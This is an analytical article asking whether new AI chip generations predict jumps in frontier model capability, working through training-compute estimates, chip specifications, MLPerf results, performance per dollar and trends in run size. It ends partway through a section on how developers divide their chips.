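# Do new generations of AI chips predict jumps in frontier model capability?

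## What is being predicted, and from what?

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network predicts text and other data well. Developers train models on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Chips of the same generation share a design. NVIDIA's recent generations are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (H100), Blackwell (GB200 and GB300) and Rubin. When each generation arrives, people predict that it will allow training runs roughly ten times larger and that the resulting models will be markedly more capable.

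Predicting jumps in frontier model capability from new chip generations involves two claims. The first is that more computing makes better models. The second is that a new chip generation makes the improvement come in a jump. The first can be true without the second, because if developers add computing steadily, using whatever chips are on sale, capability may rise steadily too.

### Counting the computation

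Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Unless stated otherwise, the count covers the final training run and excludes earlier experiments.

Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, derives the factor of six. To make a prediction, the network performs two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct every parameter afterwards takes four more. For models that activate only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

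For example, *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, describes a model with 213 million parameters. The model trained for 300,000 steps on 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The rule gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 10^19 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters that serve as look-up tables for words and need almost no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10^18.

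One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a run achieves (typically 30–50% for large runs). OpenAI's ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, used about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA V100s, which have a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The case for expecting a leap from new chips starts from the fact that chips ten times as fast would perform ten times as much computation in the same time, if everything else stayed the same.

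Outsiders often have to guess at the inputs. Epoch AI places its GPT-4 estimate in its least certain category, where the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 31 in either direction. Because companies own mixed fleets, analysts also convert capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. How tightly the chips connect is a further complication. A scale-up system is a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work as one, usually 8 in a Hopper server and 72 in a Blackwell NVL72 rack.

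Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longer stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. For text, the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln(p) is 1.39 if the model gave that token a one-in-four chance and 0.69 if it gave it a one-in-two chance. Post-training, the second stage, now includes large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Developers and outside testers then run the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

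### A chain of four links

With those terms the prediction becomes a chain:

1. New chips raise the compute available to developers.
2. More available compute raises the size of training runs.
3. Larger runs lower the loss.
4. Lower loss makes models much more capable.

Each link can hold while the next one fails. A developer can fill a new data centre with Blackwell chips and then use them to serve customers or run thousands of small experiments, leaving its largest training run no larger than before. GPT-5 even used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The same article gives an example from later in the chain, where xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model up to then, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Benchmark scores alone are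 not enough to determine whether Grok 4's loss fell less than it should have or whether a lower loss did little to improve its capability.

Training compute also grows for reasons other than better chips. Epoch AI split this growth into parts and found that faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year, larger numbers of chips 1.7 and longer training 1.5. Capability can improve without more compute, because a better method can reach the same loss with fewer operations. Researchers express this improvement as effective compute, the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result.

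### Three meanings of "step change"

People who forecast a step change may mean different things. Some mean a large gap between a model and its predecessor. Others mean a gain above the existing trend, so that a model reaches a level the trend would not have reached until many months later. Still others mean an ability that earlier models did not have at all.

An invented series of scores shows how the first two come apart. Suppose that a developer's models have been gaining 14 points a year.

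| Model | Month of release | Score | Gain over predecessor | Gain the trend would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| B | 6 | 107 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 12 | 114 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 24 | 128 | 14 | 14 |

Model D lies exactly on the trend line. It beats C by twice the usual margin, which its users could fairly call a leap, but it also took twice as long to appear. Had D scored 128 in month 18, it would have been six months ahead of the trend. Faster progress is easier to miss when it comes in small steps. A developer who released a 3-point improvement every two months would never show a large gap between models, but would gain 18 points a year against a trend of 14.

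METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model generally outperformed an early version of its predecessor and solved some tasks that had been beyond every public model METR had evaluated. METR (2026) still found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". It relied partly on evidence from Anthropic because the tasks were too easy to set an upper bound on the model's capability.

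From here on, "step change" on its own means a gain above the existing trend. We use this definition because the size of the gap between successive models depends heavily on release schedules, and finding a new ability depends on which tasks someone thought to test. The trend is also the right comparison because it already includes a great deal of compute growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run ten times larger than the last is due about every 17 months. A tenfold increase on that schedule is part of the trend and is not by itself a reason to expect a gain above it.

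### Measuring capability over time

Single benchmarks are easy to understand but poor for measuring trends in capability. Epoch AI notes that they tend to saturate within one to three years. Once most models score near 100%, the scores no longer distinguish them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the statistics that let examiners compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability C for every model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for every benchmark, all at once, so that

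expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Both are measured on an arbitrary scale on which Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences are meaningful. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around the 50% point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On the steeper one, the puzzle test ARC-AGI, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On the shallower one, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, the same models should score 39% and 59%.

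The index is calculated only from benchmark scores. If it also included compute, it could not be used to test whether compute predicts capability. The compute estimates must likewise be independent of the scores. Epoch AI infers the training compute of some secretive developers from their benchmark results, and it advises leaving those estimates out of any comparison between compute and scores.

The index is built from benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune their models to popular ones, so some models look better than they are. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

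METR's time horizon takes a different approach and expresses capability in human working time. The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve for the probability of success as tasks get longer. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

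log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t),

where t is the human time and α and β here belong to the model under test. The 50% horizon is the point where success and failure are equally likely, which is t = 2^(α/β). GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's about 2 hours 17 minutes. These numbers describe the difficulty of tasks. They do not say how long a model can work alone, and on the tasks it completes an AI is usually several times faster than a person.

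However, the same proportional increase in the horizon may not always be the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The older suite also had too few long tasks, and METR called its readings above 16 hours unreliable. METR added longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week on the new suite, but most of the human times in that suite are estimates, not measurements.

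The index and the time horizon show a similar overall pace of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The frontier has since gained 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. After revising its task suite in January, METR (2026) measured a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, also 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because both measures rely on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration on its metrics was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to tasks that are harder to grade.

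Whether a gain is above trend depends on which trend is used. The 14 points a year apply to the period since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training have gained 6 points a year. A release that added 10 points in a year would therefore be above the slower trend but below the faster one. The choice of test suite also matters, since METR's old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new one gave 131. Individual models are even harder to place, so a release slightly above the trend is weak evidence of a jump in capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertain human times, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that counting failed human attempts alone raised the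 models' horizons by 28–47%.

### Why people expect a jump, and why others doubt it

People believe that new chips predict jumps in capability mainly because of OpenAI's GPT series. Up to GPT-4, each main release used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before and was plainly better. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute, gave this pattern a mathematical form. Changes in hardware are also a reason to expect the gains to come in bursts. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar of chip spending was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to make up most purchases.

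The GPT history is better evidence of large gaps between successive models than of gains above trend. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, about 33 months later. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases a hundredfold in 34 months, so the leap users remember was about what steady growth in compute would have delivered over that time.

Doubts grew in 2025. In February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that many observers found disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. In August, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps in capability. Yet progress had sped up. He estimated that METR's time horizon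 was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

Defenders of the prediction reply that 2025 was a poor test because companies had postponed the next large increase in pretraining compute. Chips were in short supply, and post-training offered comparable gains for much less money. One forecaster, You, did not expect a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size that would have continued the GPT pattern, before 2027.

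## How much more computing does a new chip generation provide?

A chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, the Hopper chip it replaced, when both work at the same precision. Published comparisons often give much larger gains. NVIDIA, for example, puts Blackwell Ultra, the upgraded design in the GB300, at 7.5 times the H100. That figure compares 4-bit arithmetic on the GB300 with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100, and Blackwell Ultra runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit. A developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic gets the remaining gain of 2.5 times, which comes from putting two pieces of silicon in each chip, each 1.25 times as fast as the H100's single piece.

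### Speed per package and per die

A die is a single piece of silicon that does the computing. A package joins one or more dies to their memory, and NVIDIA sells each package as one GPU. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to hold each number. The speeds below are theoretical peaks in PFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations a second.

| | A100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
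| Dies per package | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit speed per package | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 16-bit speed per die | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 8-bit speed per package | – | 1.98 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 8-bit speed per die | – | 1.98 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4-bit speed per package | – | – | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 4-bit speed per die | – | – | 5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Memory per package (GB) | 80 | 80 | 186 | 288 | 288 |
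| Packages in a scale-up system | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Maximum power per package (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 (unofficial) |

NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3.96 PFLOP/s, twice the figure in the table, because it assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when enough of a network's parameters are zero. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, and speeds halve without it, according to NVIDIA's H100 datasheet. The 8-bit speeds on NVIDIA's GB200 page also assume sparsity, but the training speeds on its Rubin page do not. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 8 bits on a like-for-like basis, but comparing the two pages directly gives a ratio of 1.75. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, lists the same GB200 speeds as the table.

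The figure for Rubin's power comes from AgentWiki, an unofficial reference site, and is the least reliable number here. The other figures come from NVIDIA. The Rubin figure is compatible with NVIDIA's plan for 40,000 Rubin packages in a 100-megawatt data centre, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts for each package and everything around it.

Counting chips can mislead because a GB200 package is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, but each of its dies is only about 1.25 times as fast. NVIDIA says all Blackwell products join two dies, each as large as chipmaking equipment can print. A Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, 1.3 times as many as a Hopper die's 80 billion, and the two are made with closely related processes. So most of the gain came from putting twice as much silicon in the package.

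The package is the right unit for estimating what 100,000 purchased GPUs can do. The die is better for judging how far the technology has advanced or how much factory output a data centre needs. A site with 800,000 Blackwell dies has 400,000 packages, so mistaking dies for packages in a forecast doubles the site's estimated computing power. NVIDIA has added to the confusion by first naming its Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 dies, and later NVL72, after its 72 packages.

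### What lower precision adds, and what it risks

A chip uses fewer resources to multiply and move low-precision numbers. Until recently, halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubled the speed. NVIDIA reported that each processing block of an H100 did twice the work of an A100 block on the same number formats, and four times the work if the H100 switched to 8-bit floating-point numbers. The A100 had no 8-bit floating-point format, although it could multiply 8-bit whole numbers.

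The speed of a package rose 32-fold from the A100 at 16 bits to the GB200 at 4 bits. Faster dies account for a factor of four, adding a second die for a factor of two, and lower precision for another factor of four.

Rubin's gains depend even more on low precision. It has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, according to NVIDIA, and is 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits but 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits. NVIDIA has devoted the new silicon mainly to low-precision work, so a developer who still trained in 16-bit arithmetic would miss most of the speedup.

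The risk of using fewer bits per number is rounding error. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Training adjusts parameters in very small steps, and if the numbers are too coarse, rounding distorts the steps or removes them. The model may then end with a higher loss, or training may become unstable.

NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, reduces rounding error by storing numbers in blocks of 16 that share a scaling factor, so it can cover a narrow range in one block and a wide range in the next. The scaling factor takes 8 bits, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number, so memory use falls by a factor of about 1.8 compared with 8-bit storage rather than 2. NVIDIA says accuracy is often within about 1% of 8-bit arithmetic, but that claim is about running finished models, which tolerates low precision better than training does.

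The evidence for training is more recent. NVIDIA used NVFP4 to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, so the method works at a substantial scale. But in benchmark runs in 2025, NVIDIA switched back to 8-bit arithmetic for the last few steps to recover accuracy. It also found that NVFP4 needed significantly fewer training tokens than MXFP4, an industry-standard 4-bit format, to reach the same accuracy. The extra training that a poor format needs can therefore offset some of its gain in speed.

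FLOP counts treat a 4-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as equal, which complicates any prediction based on them. If a developer reaches ten times the FLOP of an earlier run partly by lowering precision, the increase in useful computing may be somewhat less than tenfold.

### Measured training speed

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf Training, a set of tests that time how long a system takes to train a given model to a target accuracy. Because MLCommons requires every submission to reach the target, a company cannot win with arithmetic too coarse to train the model properly. The main results for large language models on Blackwell were:

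| Round | Model trained | Chips | Minutes | Submitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 (November 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | 2,560 Blackwell | 18.79 | NVIDIA |
| 5.1 (November 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 | NVIDIA |
| 6.0 (June 2026) | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | Microsoft Azure |
| 6.0 (June 2026) | DeepSeek-V3 671B | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | CoreWeave |

The times are official results. The comparisons between generations are NVIDIA's own calculations, and speed per chip is not an official MLPerf measure.

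On Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA found that 2,560 Blackwell packages were three times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips. That exceeds the 2.5-fold gain in the specifications because the Blackwell run used 4-bit arithmetic, with 8-bit only at the end. NVIDIA reports that Blackwell's speed per chip rose 42% from the previous round, through its adoption of 4-bit training and better software. In that earlier round, Blackwell was therefore about 2.1 times as fast as Hopper (3 divided by 1.42), or barely faster per die, since each Blackwell package contains two dies.

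The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200, yet it trained up to 1.6 times as fast in round 6.0, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. NVIDIA credits the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, larger memory and higher power limit. Rubin first appeared in round 6.1, published on 16 November 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) reported up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra. Based on the chips' specifications, Rubin would be 2.3 times as fast at 4 bits and 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

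Together, the two results suggest that Rubin trains at most about 3.2 times as fast as the GB200. On its product page, NVIDIA projects a larger gain, with Rubin needing a quarter as many GPUs for the same training job. That projection is for a model with 10 trillion parameters, far larger than any in MLPerf. It could be right, because a bigger model stands to gain more from Rubin's faster links and memory, but nobody has measured it in MLPerf yet.

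Records set with different numbers of chips are a poor guide to progress between generations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026) describes a run on 1,024 Rubin packages. That run used about 4,200 chip-minutes (chips multiplied by minutes), while CoreWeave's record on 8,192 GB300s used about 16,500. By this measure, Rubin looks 3.9 times as good, about double the gain that NVIDIA measured. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of CoreWeave's cluster, since chips in larger clusters spend more time waiting for one another. NVIDIA kept 85% of the ideal speed-up on Llama 3.1 405B when it went from 512 to 5,120 Blackwell packages.

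These tests also last minutes, while a frontier training run lasts months. During a long run, chips fail and training has to resume from a saved copy. Small numerical errors also have far longer to build up. MLPerf is therefore good evidence about relative speed but weak evidence about what a developer will achieve over a whole run.

### Where a tenfold increase comes from

Suppose that a developer trains for three months (90 days, or 7.8 million seconds) in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Multiplying packages, peak speed, utilisation and time gives these totals:

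| Packages | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100 | 6 × 10^26 | 1 |
| 100,000 GB200 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 |
| 400,000 GB200 | 6 × 10^27 | 10 |

Of the tenfold increase in run size that people attribute to Blackwell, the new chip supplies a factor of 2.5. The rest comes from buying four times as many chips, so most of the increase comes from spending more. A developer that replaced its H100s one for one would get a run 2.5 times larger, which is less than seven months of progress on the existing trend of fivefold growth a year. The tenfold run would also need a site with far more power, since the 400,000 packages alone would draw up to 480 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s.

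The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the H100s ran at 40% utilisation and the new chips gained only the 2.1 times implied by the earlier MLPerf round, 100,000 GB200s would deliver about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Pretraining mostly in 4-bit arithmetic could raise the total to as much as 3 × 10^27 on the same hardware, so the choice of precision can matter almost as much as the choice of chip.

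On paper, 100,000 Rubin packages in the same run would deliver 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly nine times the figure for the same number of H100s. A developer who skipped Blackwell could therefore get almost a tenfold increase from hardware alone. But few developers skipped Blackwell, and the benchmark results so far suggest that real training will fall short of Rubin's 8-bit specification.

### Performance per dollar

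A faster chip usually costs more, so the computing that a fixed budget buys grows less than chip speed does. Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplied each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format used, so doubling the speed by halving the precision counts as no gain.

Performance per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year in the period leading up to Blackwell, but chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. This unevenness is the best evidence that hardware gains arrive in steps.

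The step took more than a year, however, because buyers switched gradually, so it looks like a jump only over a longer period. Epoch AI's quarterly figures put Blackwell at 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 60% by the second quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of that year.

Increased spending also contributed far more to the growth in computing power than better performance per dollar did. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose about 2.5 times, while quarterly spending on the chips in the dataset rose 16 times, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. Together, these increases raised the computing power added each quarter roughly 40-fold. Spending had already grown sevenfold by mid-2024, while performance per dollar barely moved. Total computing power therefore need not jump when a better chip is released.

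Most of the increase in the tenfold example comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 delivers about 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100, close to NVIDIA's own figure of nearly two. At the prices behind Epoch's estimate, 100,000 H100s cost $2.6 billion and 400,000 GB200s cost about $15 billion. The tenfold increase therefore combines a factor of 1.8 from better performance per dollar with a factor of 5.7 from extra spending.

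The GB300 provides 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, but its lead over the GB200 depends on 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the two are equally fast and the GB300 costs more, so a developer training at 8 bits would get only about 1.55 times the H100's performance per dollar. Some of the improvement in Epoch AI's data is therefore available only to developers who can use 4-bit arithmetic.

### Chips from Google and Amazon

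Not every leading model depends on NVIDIA's release schedule. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as NVIDIA's chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an NVIDIA H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times, even though a single Trainium2 is slower than an H100. This is mainly because Google and Amazon pay roughly what their manufacturing partners charge, while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's large profit margin. Outside developers who rent TPUs pay Google's margin too, so the price advantage goes mostly to the chips' owners. In the last quarter of 2025, these two chips made up 5% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked and about 11% of the computing power.

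Newer TPUs are also powerful individually. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The average chip matched 2.5 H100s, the same as a GB200 package at 8 bits. The total computing power shipped doubled in a single quarter. The number of chips rose by 65% and the computing power per chip by only about 20%, so here too volume contributed more than the new design.

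Direct comparisons of training speed are scarcer. Google (2026) published ten results in MLPerf's November 2026 round, on its seventh-generation Ironwood TPUs and on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. Schilling (2026) reported in *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Google kept pace with NVIDIA. But much of the comparison is still missing because only NVIDIA had results on every test, as Koparkar (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. Because three chip families have separate schedules, any single generation matters less to the industry as a whole.

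### From launch to trained model

A new chip cannot affect released models until manufacturers have produced it in bulk, data centres have installed it and developers have completed a training run. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024, and large sales began in the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, but they may then wait for a building, power or network equipment. Engineers also have to adapt their software, and the 42% improvement between two MLPerf rounds shows how much speed early users can leave unused. Pretraining then takes months, and post-training and safety tests follow.

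OpenAI's models give a rough measure of the whole delay. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, used both Hopper and GB200 systems, according to NVIDIA. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026, and OpenAI trained and served it entirely on GB200s. Its release came 23 months after Blackwell's announcement and 14 to 16 months after the first large sales. NVIDIA did not give the size of either training run, so these dates show when the chips came into use, not when they made a much larger run possible. The switch between generations was also gradual, since GPT-5.2 used both.

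Upgrades within a generation spread the gains out further. CRN Asia's *In DeepSeek era, Nvidia fixes on Blackwell Ultra’s AI money-making potential* (2025) reported that NVIDIA revealed Blackwell Ultra in March 2025. By the third quarter of that year, buyers were spending more on the GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra, than on the older GB200. Many developers will therefore upgrade to Rubin from a chip that is already better than the first Blackwell.

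Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA formally launched Rubin in January 2026, with systems due in the second half of the year. By November, Rubin was moving into full production. If it follows Blackwell's timetable, the first leading models trained entirely on Rubin should appear between late 2027 and early 2028. These dates are uncertain because they are based on one company's experience with one generation, but that experience is enough reason not to attribute the frontier models released in 2026 to Rubin.

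## Do training runs grow when the supply of chips does?

Training runs do grow with the supply of chips over several years, but a company can add many chips without making its next training run larger. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

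### The record of run sizes

Epoch AI estimates from its database of AI models that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. To get this figure, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time for language models that ranked among the five largest at their release. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found similar growth, 4 to 5 times a year, whether it used notable models of all kinds, frontier models, language models alone or the largest models of the leading companies.

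Epoch AI estimates that training runs have grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. They were therefore already growing at nearly today's pace a decade before the A100 went on sale, so no single chip generation can account for the trend.

The most recent part of the trend line is the least certain, because the leading developers have stopped publishing the details of their training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the runs for at least two later models were probably larger.

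| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Secondhand reports of hardware and duration | Estimated |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 1–6 × 10^26 | Benchmark scores, or size of the cluster | Estimated |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's database | Estimated |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | about 10^27 | Assumed share of Anthropic's chips | Guessed |
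| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 1.6 × 10^27 | OpenAI's chip count, with the rest assumed | Chip count disclosed, compute guessed |

The figure for Claude Mythos 5 is the least well supported. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic's main campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. If 300,000 of them trained one model for three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the run would use 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The number of chips used is a guess, and the estimate is proportional to it.

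The figure for Astra uses the same assumptions, but OpenAI has at least said that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs. By that estimate, Astra's run was about 75 times larger than GPT-4's. Growth of fivefold a year over the 42 months between the two releases would have made it 280 times larger. The shortfall is well within the error of the two figures, so it is poor evidence that growth has slowed. The figures also don't suggest that run sizes rose above their trend when Blackwell arrived.

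### Tenfold growth in 17 months

The 17-month schedule for tenfold increases comes from a short calculation:

12 × log(10) / log(5) ≈ 17 months.

If training compute grows 5 times a year, the largest run becomes ten times larger in about 17 months. At 4 times a year this takes about 20 months, and at 6 times a year about 15. On the 5-times trend, a tenfold larger run that comes 12 months after the previous record is twice as large as expected, while one that comes after 24 months is less than half as large as expected. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, the trend reaches 5 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026, so a run of that size then would be no larger than the trend predicts.

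The table gives Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth since 2018 in more detail. The last column shows how much each cause would contribute to a tenfold increase at the same shares.

| Cause | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth | Part of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% | 2.5× |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% | 2.1× |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% | 1.8× |

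The three causes multiply, so their shares are calculated from logarithms. Their product, about 3.6, is lower than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly over the same period, mainly because some models lack data on at least one cause. Utilisation may have added a little, but only 22 models had usable figures. Among the five largest models at any time, the number of chips had an even larger share, about 48%. Faster chips alone would take nearly seven years to produce a tenfold increase.

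Longer runs cannot go on contributing indefinitely, because a developer who starts a very long run commits to methods and chips that soon fall behind. Suppose that methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate g, and that a developer wants the best model by a fixed date. A run of length L has to start L earlier, with worse methods and chips, so its value is proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

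which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. That makes g equal to ln(3) + ln(1.35), or 1.40 a year, and the best length 8.6 months.

The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else compensated, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

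### How companies divide their chips

The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The runs have grown faster partly because they last longer and partly because the leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

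Epoch AI's estimates for the five best-equipped developers at the end of 2025 were:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Division of 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | About half research and training, half serving users |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Unknown |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | About 60% research and training |
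| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Unknown |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Unknown |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chips using NVIDIA's sales mix and the power each server draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave 1.64 million chips. The figure for Anthropic depends on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's computing power goes to the AI lab. It thinks DeepMind's share of Google's total could be from a third to two-thirds.

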